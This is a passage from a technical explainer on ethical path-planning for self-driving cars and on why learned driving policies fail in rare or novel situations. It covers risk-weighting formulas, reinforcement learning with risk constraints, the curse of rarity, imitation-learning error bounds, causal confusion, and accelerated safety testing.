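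Taking the maximum over time avoids adding probabilities that are not independent, since a car that is close to a cyclist now will probably still be close a tenth of a second later. But it also gives three seconds beside a cyclist the same score as one equally dangerous instant. For the car, the check against $R_{max}$ combines the risks from all possible collisions. For everyone else, the planner counts only the risk of a collision with the car, so a cyclist squeezed between the car and a lorry gets no extra weight for the danger from the lorry.

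### Two paths and five principles

Suppose the car passing a cyclist has two valid paths. Path A carries a risk of 0.010 for the cyclist and 0.001 for the car's occupant. Path B, further from the cyclist, carries a risk of 0.004 for the cyclist and 0.008 for the occupant. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores everyone else on the road.

| Principle | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
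| Lowest total risk | 0.011 | 0.012 | A |
| Priority for the worst-off (highest individual risk) | 0.010 | 0.008 | B |
| Equal treatment (difference between the two) | 0.009 | 0.004 | B |

The planner needs a single score, so it adds the principles together with weights:

$$J_{risk} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The first term, $J_B$, is the average risk per person, which is 0.0055 for path A and 0.0060 for path B. The second, $J_E$, is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. With only two people, it is the difference in the table.

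The third term, $J_M = (\max_i H_i)^\gamma$, represents priority for the worst-off. It uses the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, rather than the individual risks in the table, and the exponent $\gamma \geq 1$ reduces its influence. If the car would hit the cyclist equally hard on either path, this term may be the same for both, in which case it doesn't help decide how much room to leave. It mostly rewards driving slowly, because a slower impact does less harm.

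With the third term equal and nobody at fault, path A wins only if $w_B$ is more than ten times $w_E$. With equal weights, path B wins with the lower score, 0.0100 to 0.0145. However, the equality term can produce a strange result. A path C that put a risk of 0.008 on each person would double the cyclist's risk compared with path B without reducing the occupant's. Yet with equal weights it would score 0.0080 and beat path B, because both people would face the same risk.

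Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It applies to these formulas for any number of people whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$, because raising the lowest individual risk then improves the combined score of the first two terms. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations, where the other terms may have hidden this effect. A small equality weight would avoid the problem.

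The last term, $J_R$, reduces the weight of risk to people who are responsible for the danger. The planner multiplies each person's risk by a responsibility value $r_i$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, and subtracts the result from the total. If the cyclist has run a red light and $r_i$ is 0.5, the average risk falls to 0.003 on path A and 0.005 on path B. With equal weights, the planner still chooses path B because the equality term doesn't depend on fault.

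Responsibility can come from breaking a traffic rule, driving a heavy vehicle that endangers others, or having had room to avoid the collision, as a driver who hits the car in front usually had. To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area that each road user could physically and lawfully reach. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's lawful area, the cyclist counts as responsible for it. How large $r_i$ should be for a given offence remains open. How to account for motive is also unresolved, since the software cannot distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is fleeing an attacker.

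The figures above assume that the planner averages $J_R$ over the people present, as it does for $J_B$. The formula in the 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues doesn't divide $J_R$ by the number of people. Without that division, a high enough $r_i$ would turn a rule-breaker's risk into a benefit, but the researchers say that the car must never seek to increase such a person's risk for no reason.

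This mathematics does not determine the weights. Geisslinger later derived a set from a survey of 247 people, who tended to favour minimising total risk. The planner's main advantage is that its weights are explicit, so one can use pencil and paper to find a problem such as levelling down.

### How long the calculation takes

Geisslinger timed a prototype written in Python, running on one core of a laptop processor. A planner without the risk calculation needed about 1.1 milliseconds per candidate path. Assessing risk added 1.3 milliseconds and assessing responsibility another 0.3, for a total of about 2.7. Predicting the movements of five road users took 85 milliseconds per cycle regardless of the number of candidate paths, and calculating their lawful areas took 22 milliseconds.

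On these figures, a cycle with 25 candidates takes about 175 milliseconds and one with 100 takes about 377. Both are too slow for ten cycles a second. But the planner evaluates each candidate independently, so engineers could spread the work over many processor cores, and a faster programming language would save more time. Geisslinger expects the method to run on a real car after such changes, which seems reasonable.

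Combining the ethical principles into a score takes less than two millionths of a second per path, or about 0.1 per cent of the added computing effort. Most of the rest goes on calculating collision probabilities (37 per cent), estimating harm (25 per cent) and checking for fixed obstacles such as the road's edge (24 per cent). If a planner already estimates risk for each person, its maker could hardly claim that it left out ethical weights for lack of computing time.

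In TUM's announcement, *Autonomous driving* (2023), Geisslinger says that the algorithm chooses among "thousands of possible behaviors" in a fraction of a second. But at 2.7 milliseconds each, the prototype would need 2.7 seconds for a thousand. According to the announcement, the researchers had so far tested the software only in simulation and planned road tests with EDGAR, the university's research vehicle.

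### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others built by hand to be dangerous. The "ethical" planner used the formulas above, the "selfish" one minimised only the car's own risk, and the "standard" one did not account for risk. Since risk was close to zero most of the time, they looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

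Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical and selfish planners exposed the car to similar risk, but the ethical one exposed others to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Compared with the selfish planner, it reduced their risk by more than it raised the car's. They still faced the highest risk, because a collision injures them more severely.

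The reduction in risk is partly a result of how the test was designed, because the ethical planner minimises a quantity that the researchers then use to judge it. A lower value therefore mainly shows that the optimisation works. Harm in the simulated crashes is a more independent measure, and it differed less between the planners. Total harm to people outside the car was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They may well be right, but the evidence that the ethical planner injures fewer people is still rather weak.

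The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. The results therefore cover only four of the five principles.

### Learning the weights in advance

The TUM planner recalculates risks in every cycle. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes a system, EthicAR, that does this during training instead. EthicAR learns by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. It earns rewards for keeping a suitable speed and reaching its destination, and loses points for crashing or leaving the road. A separate penalty for risk uses the TUM formulas for total risk, equality and the worst-off, but not the one for responsibility.

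Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \leq \eta$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward over a drive, $D(\pi)$ is the expected risk cost and $\eta$ is a limit that the researchers choose. In practice, the training program solves

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\,[J(\pi) - \lambda(D(\pi) - \eta)]$$

The number $\lambda$ is the penalty on each unit of risk. It rises while the policy's risk is above the limit and falls while the risk is below it. Engineers therefore choose how much risk to allow, and training finds the penalty that achieves it.

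The limit $\eta$ protects individuals less than $R_{max}$ does, because it applies to an average over many drives, whereas the TUM planner applies $R_{max}$ to every path. A policy can stay within $\eta$ and still occasionally expose one person to a high risk, as long as its other drives are safe enough.

Once trained, EthicAR drives without computing the risk formulas. The network receives about 60 numbers describing the car, its route, up to eight vehicles and up to four pedestrians or cyclists. It outputs a sideways position, a speed and the time in which to reach them, and hand-written code turns these into a smooth path. A small network can compute its outputs very quickly. However, changing the moral weights requires retraining the network.

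Training has a difficulty of its own, because the risk cost is nearly zero at most moments. Reinforcement learning often stores past moments in a memory and learns from them repeatedly. If the program picked them evenly, it would seldom see a dangerous one. EthicAR gives each stored moment $i$ a priority

$$p_i = \omega_r|\delta_{r,i}| + \omega_c|\delta_{c,i}|$$

where $\delta_r$ and $\delta_c$ are the errors in the network's estimates of future reward and future risk cost. The weights $\omega_r$ and $\omega_c$ shift towards whichever error is larger. Strictly speaking, the memory replays moments that the network predicted badly, but as risk is usually near zero, these include many of the dangerous ones. Replaying them cannot add a kind of danger that never came up in training.

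Li and Okhrin trained each version for 1.5 million steps of 0.1 seconds each on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's published traffic recordings, and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risk and its spread under the strictest limit, $\eta = 0.6$, except for the last two systems, which had no such limit.

| System | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, counting everyone's risk | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |
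| EthicAR, counting only the car's risk | 0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.099 ± 0.070 |
| Everyone's risk, without prioritised replay | 0.049 ± 0.020 | 0.165 ± 0.135 |
| Everyone's risk, without the network's short-term memory | 0.046 ± 0.023 | 0.213 ± 0.193 |
| Everyone's risk, as a penalty in the reward | 0.045 ± 0.015 | 0.158 ± 0.135 |
| No risk cost | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.398 ± 0.177 |

Even a policy trained to protect only its own car put much less risk on others than one trained without a risk cost, presumably because it had fewer near-collisions of any kind. The ablation, which removed one component at a time, suggests that the training method matters at least as much as the moral content of the cost. Without prioritised replay, counting everyone's risk protected others no better than counting only the car's (0.165 against 0.154). Without the network's short-term memory, it protected them less well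 (0.213 against 0.158).

The advantage of full EthicAR over its selfish version is less certain, since the spreads are about as large as the averages and there were only 75 test scenarios. Li and Okhrin conclude that considering others also makes the car safer. This holds at the two stricter limits, but at $\eta = 1.0$ the selfish version had the lower risk to the car, 0.025 against 0.031. They also write that a stricter limit reduced risk in both versions, but the selfish version's risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099 as the limit tightened.

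One of the test scenes resembles the overtaking example. The car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with congestion in the opposite lane. The policy without a risk cost and two of the reduced versions tried to overtake with an uncomfortably small gap, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist.

The test leaves out much of the danger of mispredicting pedestrians and cyclists. Li and Okhrin used a neural network to predict how vehicles would move, but for pedestrians and cyclists they added random noise to the path each person actually followed in the recording. Using hindsight in training is not a fault in itself. However, errors scattered around the true path are milder than those of a real predictor, which may wrongly assign a high probability to a child waiting at the kerb. Li and Okhrin also assume that the car detects everyone reliably.

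Their estimate of collision probability has another gap. It is zero unless the outline of the car overlaps the predicted outline of the other road user. If they overlap, it is

$$P = e^{-D^2/2}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the car and the other person's expected position, measured relative to the uncertainty of the prediction. Passing a cyclist with 20 centimetres between the two outlines therefore counts as free of risk. A cost meant to teach a car to leave cyclists more room should not have that property.

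### Learning from human raters

Both systems rely on principles that researchers wrote down. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead tried to have a program learn the moral ranking from people's judgements. The program would take control only when braking could no longer prevent a collision, and would choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. They trained it on 160 written scenarios and tested it on another 40. It received each scenario as a list of 40 numbers, including the number of pedestrians in each direction.

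Two raters compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. From their answers, the researchers trained a reward model, a network that gives each action a score. It estimates the probability that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores. The program then learned to choose actions, with the reward model supplying 70 per cent of its reward and fixed safety rules the other 30.

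For every scenario, the researchers also had a label for the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. The trained program agreed with this label in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When they removed the human feedback and rewarded the program directly, agreement reached a peak of 90.3 per cent. (A second set of labels, meant to represent Kant's ethics, always said to stay on course. It served only to check that the training worked.)

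Mbrice and colleagues think the program faithfully learned what the raters valued. In about half the scenarios it chose self-sacrifice over the action that would minimise casualties, and they argue that the raters had rewarded heroism, or had preferred inaction to actively redirecting harm. If they are right, people approve of minimising casualties in theory but reward something else in practice, which would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to teach cars ethics through human feedback.

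But a simpler explanation is that the reward model learned noise. Two raters supply very little data about human morality, and Mbrice and colleagues accept that individual quirks could explain the result. They also report that the learned reward levelled off while performance on the casualty measure kept falling, which they describe as overfitting to "human preference noise". That description is hard to reconcile with their claim that the program's behaviour is not an artefact of a failed model.

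The pattern of errors also favours the simpler explanation. The program sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left would have minimised casualties in 100 of the 200 scenarios. Neither admiration for self-sacrifice nor a dislike of intervening explains this difference, unless the scenarios placed systematically different things on each side. A program that always swerved left would have matched the label in half the scenarios, which is better than 42.5 per cent.

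The recovery to 90.3 per cent fits both explanations, because removing the feedback would remove its effect whether it reflected a real moral preference or random noise. The two percentages also may not be comparable, since no whole number of scenarios out of 40 gives 90.3 per cent, and that figure probably comes from a different measurement made during training. Counting how often the raters chose self-sacrifice in the original comparisons would be a more direct test, and repeating the experiment with a few hundred raters would be better still. For now, the experiment gives more reason to be cautious about small preference data sets than to draw conclusions about human ethics.

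### Every score starts with a list of people

These experiments suggest that scoring paths quickly enough is easier than identifying who is near the car and predicting where they will go. With optimised software, a planner could probably score a few hundred paths within a cycle, and a trained policy does not have to calculate the scores at all.

In the two-path example, total risk and priority for the worst-off led to different choices. But suppose the real risk to the cyclist is 20 per cent higher than estimated on both paths. The totals are then 0.0130 for path A and 0.0128 for path B, so both principles favour path B. An error of that size in a predicted collision probability would not be unusual. In close cases like this one, a better prediction may therefore change the car's choice as much as a different moral principle would.

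If the car does not detect the cyclist, the planner counts only the occupant's risk, which is 0.001 on path A and 0.008 on path B. It therefore takes path A, which passes closer to the cyclist. Every principle in the table either favors path A or rates the two paths equally, because each is applied only to the people the car has detected. The maximum acceptable risk doesn't protect the cyclist either, because the planner compares it with the same incomplete estimate.

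Geisslinger and colleagues considered only uncertainty about how people the car has already detected will move. Geisslinger's dissertation acknowledges that a car may detect some groups less well than others, but leaves this problem to the recognition software. If that software overlooked people in yellow raincoats, the planner would leave them out of its calculations, even if its weights treated everyone equally.

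*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that a car's decisions must also take account of how each road user sees the risk. A cyclist who hasn't noticed the car behind may move out to avoid a pothole, while one who has looked back probably won't. This is sensible, but it means the car must infer one more thing about people it may not have recognised correctly.

In a novel situation, these estimates can all be wrong at once. The prediction network may mistake a person crawling out of a crashed car for debris, or predict that they will stay where they are. The planner then finishes its calculation on time but uses a low collision probability, with no indication that the figure is unreliable.

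## Why do learned policies fail in rare and new situations?

If a network mistakes a person crawling out of a crashed car for debris, it was probably trained on recordings in which nearly everyone walks. More recordings of ordinary streets would not help much. The few informative samples can have little effect on training when there are millions of others. A policy that imitates human drivers also makes small errors that lead it into situations no recorded driver faced, and it may rely on cues that work in the training data but fail later. The same car can have all of these problems.

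### One informative sample in a million

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of samples and calculates, for each one, how changing each parameter would affect the result. Averaging these results gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to improve performance over all the data. If the estimate is noisy, many of the steps go the wrong way.

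Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, examined this noise when hardly any sample bears on safety. Call the safety-critical samples $B$ and all the others $A$, and let $Y_i$ be what sample $X_i$ contributes to the gradient for one parameter. The ordinary estimate, $\tilde{\mu}$, averages the contributions of all $n$ samples. A filtered estimate, $\hat{\mu}$, replaces the contributions from $A$ with zero:

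$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \qquad\qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\, I_B(X_i)$$

Here $I_B$ is 1 for a sample in $B$ and 0 for any other, and $I_A$ is the reverse. Their Theorem 1 rests on two assumptions:

$$E[Y\, I_A(X)] = 0 \qquad\qquad E[Y^2\, I_B(X)] = E[Y^2]\,P(B)$$

Under the first, the contributions of the ordinary samples cancel out on average. Under the second, an ordinary sample's contribution is typically as large as a critical one's. If the critical samples make up a share $P(B) = 10^{-r}$ of the data, both estimates are correct on average, but

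$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{\mu}) \;\geq\; 10^{r}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu})$$

By the second assumption, filtering shrinks the mean square of the contributions by a factor of $10^r$. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. Both estimates have the same mean, so we subtract the same amount from each mean square, which can't reduce the ratio between them. Filtering therefore shrinks the variance by a factor of at least $10^r$.

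Suppose that one sample in a million is informative, so $r = 6$, and that the network has a single parameter. Every informative sample contributes +1, and every other sample contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both assumptions then hold, and the true gradient is 0.000001. After a million samples, the ordinary estimate has a typical error of 0.001, a thousand times the true gradient. The filtered estimate has a typical error of 0.000001. The ordinary estimate would need a trillion samples to be as accurate.

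The filter gains all of this by discarding noise, and it doesn't make informative samples more common. A batch of 1,000 samples contains no informative ones 99.9% of the time, and the filtered estimate is then zero. If informative samples become ten times scarcer, the ratio of the two variances rises tenfold. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity because they define rarity as a logarithm.

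The theorem describes real training only as far as its two assumptions hold, and they are hard to satisfy at the same time. Liu and Feng argue that the second holds best at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. But the first is least plausible then, because the network still has a lot to learn from ordinary driving, such as how to keep to a lane. Once the network handles ordinary traffic well, the first becomes more plausible, but the contributions from ordinary samples also shrink, which undermines the second. Liu and Feng say that neither has to hold strictly. As a task that fits the first, they give the example of training simulated traffic to provoke collisions with a car under test, where uneventful driving is useless. For training the car itself, the factor $10^r$ is better taken as a sign of how large the problem can get than as a measurement.

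Filtering also requires knowing which samples are critical. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng point out that training needs near misses as well as crashes, because the actions that made the difference can only be identified by comparing failures with successes. Even in the recording of a crash, everything before the first dangerous manoeuvre may be uninformative. They report that in recognition tasks ordinary samples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, whereas existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

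The shortage gets worse as the system improves. Liu and Feng estimate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would cover about 100 million miles for each fatal crash. At that rate, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would have produced about two fatal crashes. A fleet ten times safer would have about one per billion miles. If informative samples fall from one in a million to one in ten million, $r$ rises from 6 to 7.

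People step into the road in front of a safe car as often as in front of a dangerous one. But once the car handles these encounters comfortably, more of them do little to improve it. Its remaining weaknesses show up only in less common combinations, such as a person stepping out at night from behind a lorry with its hazard lights on. The theorem gives good reason to expect each additional mile to improve a learned policy less, but it doesn't limit how safe the policy can become.

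### Small errors that compound

Imitation has another weakness, even with plenty of recordings. Competent drivers seldom drift to the edge of their lane, so their recordings rarely show how to get back. When a policy drifts slightly, its camera image differs slightly from those in its training data, so it steers a little worse and drifts further. This can put the policy in an unfamiliar situation even on an ordinary road.

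Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell on how bad this can get. Suppose the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and the learned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations that the human expert reaches. Over $T$ steps,

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$$

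where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the extra cost can be as high as 10. Over 200 steps it can reach 40.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally, using a policy that gets every step wrong after its first error. In the earlier 100-step example, such a policy makes no errors in about 90 per cent of runs. In the other runs, the first error comes about halfway through on average, so some 50 steps go wrong. The average over all runs is 4.9 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. A longer run increases both the chance of a first error and the number of steps that error can spoil.

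The dependence on $T$ can become linear if the learner gets corrections in the states that it reaches itself. In the method that Ross and colleagues call DAgger, the learner drives, an expert marks what they would have done at each point, and the training program adds these answers to the data and trains again. If the policy's error rate in its own states is $\epsilon$, then

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + u\,\epsilon\,T$$

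where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts correctly from then on. With $u = 1$ and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.1.

The value of $u$ depends on whether the expert could still recover. A good driver who drifts 20 centimetres is back in the middle of the lane within a second or two, so $u$ is small. A driver who pulls out in front of a lorry may have no way to recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the second bound no better than the first. Corrections therefore give the weakest guarantee in the emergencies where a split-second decision matters most.

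Both formulas are worst-case bounds, so they don't predict how a particular car will perform, though Ross and colleagues note that the quadratic cost does occur in some problems. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that part of the problem comes from how the learner measures its errors. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the lower the probability it gave to the expert's action. With this loss, recordings alone are enough for the cost to grow only linearly with $T$, if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and one policy covers all time steps. The analysis also assumes that some setting of the network's parameters would reproduce the expert exactly. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitation worse.

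Guarantees of this sort are less reassuring for cars than they look, because they rely on matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. A learner can do that when choosing between "left" and "right", but it will almost never output exactly the same steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert is simple and the controlled system damps disturbances by itself. In the proof, the recordings are consistent with two different systems, and the commands that steady one of them destabilise the other.

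Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system. Sending no commands gave larger errors at first, but in the long run it worked better than every policy they had trained. They designed the system to be difficult, so the result does not show that cars behave this way. They also found that recordings covering a wide enough range of states around the expert's usual path can prevent the growth in errors, as can policies that commit to several actions at a time. In the simulation, policies that executed four or eight actions without looking at new input accumulated less error than policies that chose one action at a time. A car using such a policy would react more slowly. At ten steps a second, eight actions take 0.8 seconds, which is all the time available to react to the pedestrian 25 metres ahead.

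### Cues that stop working

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate another way for imitation to fail. A network learns to drive from images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road the light never comes on, because nobody has braked, and the car does not stop for a pedestrian. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered, has only the road to go by and drives well.

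De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of braking as its cause. Both networks in the example fit the recordings, and testing them on more recordings of the same kind would not show which one is safe. Machine-learning researchers call the underlying problem underspecification. Several policies satisfy the training objective equally well on the data, and incidental details, such as the random starting values of the parameters, can determine which one training produces. These policies behave alike until they meet a situation where one cue appears without another that always accompanied it in the data.

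Wang and colleagues showed the effect in a realistic driving game, and de Haan and colleagues reproduce their results. Two policies with the same architecture learned from overhead images. One also received the car's recent path, which should be useful.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
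| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with more information predicted the recorded drivers' actions better but drove much worse. This is probably because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment earlier, so a policy can predict their next action from the recent path without using information about the road. The results vary widely, and the collision figures alone would be weak evidence, but all three driving measures favour the policy that predicted the recorded drivers less accurately. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong when they displayed the player's previous move on the screen.

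Developers still use tests that cannot detect this. In an open-loop test, a program compares the policy's planned path with the path a human drove, and the policy never controls the car. According to *CausalVAD* (2026), planners that rely on their own history do exceptionally well in such tests. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which removing the sensor input barely changed the scores on a common open-loop benchmark.

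Guo and colleagues then examined SparseDrive, a published end-to-end planner, on 81 moments from recorded traffic. They deleted each detected road user in turn from the planner's internal list and measured how far the planned path changed. They counted a road user as relevant if a separate formula, based on position, speed and type, estimated that it could physically affect the car. Deleting a relevant road user changed the path by 4.6 per cent on average, compared with 0.5 per cent for an irrelevant one, so the planner responded mainly to relevant road users. However, deleting the most influential irrelevant road user at each moment changed the path by 4.8 per cent on average, about as much as deleting a typical relevant one.

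This last comparison exaggerates the problem, because it sets the largest of roughly 40 values at each moment against an average. The formula also gives zero relevance to anyone standing still beside the lane, although a careful driver would slow down for a child at the kerb. So some of the influence that Guo and colleagues call spurious may be sensible caution. The audit is good evidence that even a capable planner reacts to things it should probably ignore, but it does not show how often this would lead to bad driving.

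Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five small vision-language models on videos of accidents to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. Waymo uses this type of network for unfamiliar scenes. Oh and Lee then hid part of the picture in the moments before the collision. People who took the same test changed their decision mainly when the object that caused the accident was hidden. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision in 45.7 per cent of cases when the cause was hidden, 45.7 per cent when an irrelevant object was hidden and 45.8 per cent when a patch of background was hidden. Training it to explain how the accident could have been avoided made it change its decision more often, but did not make those changes depend more on whether the cause was hidden.

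A model that reverses nearly half its decisions when a patch of background is altered may simply be unstable, rather than dependent on a particular misleading cue, and that instability would hide any sensitivity it has to the real cause. The models were also poor at the task to begin with. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop in only about 22 per cent of the cases that called for it. Oh and Lee accept that their findings may not apply to closed or specialised driving models. Their test does provide a way to check whether a decision depends on the hazard, which a driving score cannot show.

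### Events that are not in the data

The rarity theorem applies only to events that occur in the data. If an event never occurs there, its share of the data is zero, and so is the filtered estimate, however many samples the program draws.

The network still produces an output when such an event happens, and this output depends on how it extrapolates. Suppose the correct outputs for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 3. Two functions that fit perfectly are

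$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

For an input of 5, $f$ gives 5 and $g$ gives 29. Both fit the data equally well, so which kind of function a neural network learns depends on its architecture and training method. These tend to produce something smooth, more like $f$ than $g$. This is a large part of why networks often give sensible answers to inputs they have never received.

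But smooth extrapolation is not always safe. The closest match in the data to a burning vehicle beside a clear lane may be a broken-down vehicle beside a clear lane, which recorded drivers rightly passed, so a policy that extrapolates smoothly from those cases drives past the fire. The same tendency probably helps with a person in an unusual costume, since the nearest familiar thing is another person. Whether extrapolation works therefore depends on whether the features the network uses to match situations are also the ones that matter for safety. Guo and colleagues make a related point about misleading cues. If a false cue accompanies the real one throughout the training data, no statistic of those data can separate them, so the distinction has to come from other information, in their case the geometry and physics of the scene.

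A fleet's first recording of a burning vehicle comes too late to help the people in that incident, but it makes the situation a rare event, so the theorem then applies, at first with a very large $r$.

Human drivers meet new situations too, and they usually cope after far less practice. Liu and Feng say a human driver typically trains for less than 100 hours, which is under 3,000 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. The earlier version of their paper says American drivers crash about twice per million miles. At that rate, fewer than one learner in a hundred would crash during training. Even if learners crash ten times as often, most pass their test without a crash. People evidently learn to avoid crashes with almost no crashes to learn from. The curse of rarity therefore limits programs that learn by averaging over samples from the task itself, and other ways of learning may avoid it.

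The comparison somewhat favors human drivers. The 100 hours leave out the 17 years that a 17-year-old learner has spent watching things move, fall, burn and break. The crash rate also covers all driving, most of it routine, with no separate figure for situations new to the driver. It would be useful to know how often people handle those situations badly, for example by freezing or swerving into something worse.

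Still, people have two advantages that a system does not get by imitating recorded driving. They can slow down for something ahead without first working out what it is, and they can use knowledge from outside driving. Someone who has never seen a car on fire knows from bonfires and kitchens that fire is hot and spreads, and that fuel can explode, so they will hesitate before taking the clear lane beside the burning car.

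## Can more data, simulation or models that reason close the gap?

A developer who wants a car to hesitate beside a burning vehicle could look for recordings of fires, simulate some, or use a model that has learned from text and pictures that fire is dangerous. Searching for recordings helps only with events that some car has encountered. Simulation and general knowledge might also prepare a car for new situations, but a simulator depicts only what its makers or its data supply, and the model may not apply what it learned about fire in time.

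### Dangerous moments as test material

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a way to evaluate driverless cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster by reducing the number of test miles needed. The researchers trained the virtual drivers around the car to make dangerous mistakes. They did not change the car's own software, so the speedup is not a gain in safety or in how fast the car learns.

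Virtual drivers that learn by trial and error have the same trouble as the car, because almost nothing they do leads to a crash. Dense reinforcement learning therefore removes the uneventful stretches. A closely related version in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) first scores each state $s$ of the traffic:

$$V(s) = \sum_{a} Q(s,a)\,\phi(a \mid s)$$

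Here $\phi(a \mid s)$ is how often real drivers take action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average of several separate estimates of how likely a crash is afterwards. A state is critical if $V(s)$ is above zero. The program starts each round of training in a critical state, deletes the uncritical states and joins the remaining ones into a shorter chain. It then passes the crash signal backwards along this chain. In a minute of traffic at ten steps a second, the signal might otherwise travel through hundreds of states to reach the lane change that caused the crash, but if only five states are critical, it travels through only those five.

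A test full of reckless drivers makes any car look bad, so the tester has to correct for the recklessness. The standard correction is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $n$ is the number of test miles and $I_i$ is 1 if mile $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The other drivers' behaviour in that mile, $x_i$, has probability $p$ in real traffic and $q$ in the test.

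Simulated traffic with unusually dangerous drivers can measure a car's crash rate in far fewer miles, but the test does not make the car safer. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in a million miles, and the car under test crashes in one out of ten. In ordinary traffic, ten such crashes would take 100 million miles. If the virtual drivers cut in once every hundred miles, ten crashes take 10,000 miles. Because the cut-ins are 10,000 times more frequent than in ordinary traffic, each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash, which gives the true rate of one per ten million miles. The test has used 99.99 per cent fewer miles. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* reports the same saving for the real system.

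The experiments used a real car on an urban and a highway test track in Michigan, with virtual vehicles around it. According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the researchers mainly varied moving objects and road geometry, although they could extend the method to conditions such as weather. This limit matters because the correction needs a value for $p$. If the traffic model gives burning vehicles a probability of zero, a crash beside one adds nothing to the estimate, even if someone stages the fire. The method works well for rare dangers that somebody already recognises, but the filter can discard unrecognised ones. When every estimate of $Q$ misses a danger, $V(s)$ is zero, and the program deletes the state together with the uneventful driving, which may remove the only recording of that danger.

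### Near misses and the seesaw problem

Henry Liu, who led this work and co-wrote the analysis of the curse of rarity, has since used dangerous moments to train the car itself. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* describes the research, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. In simulated testing, Liu says, near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes. Training on both instead of crashes alone would lower $r$, the exponent in the rarity theorem, by about three. Near misses also include an action that avoided a crash, which crash recordings lack.

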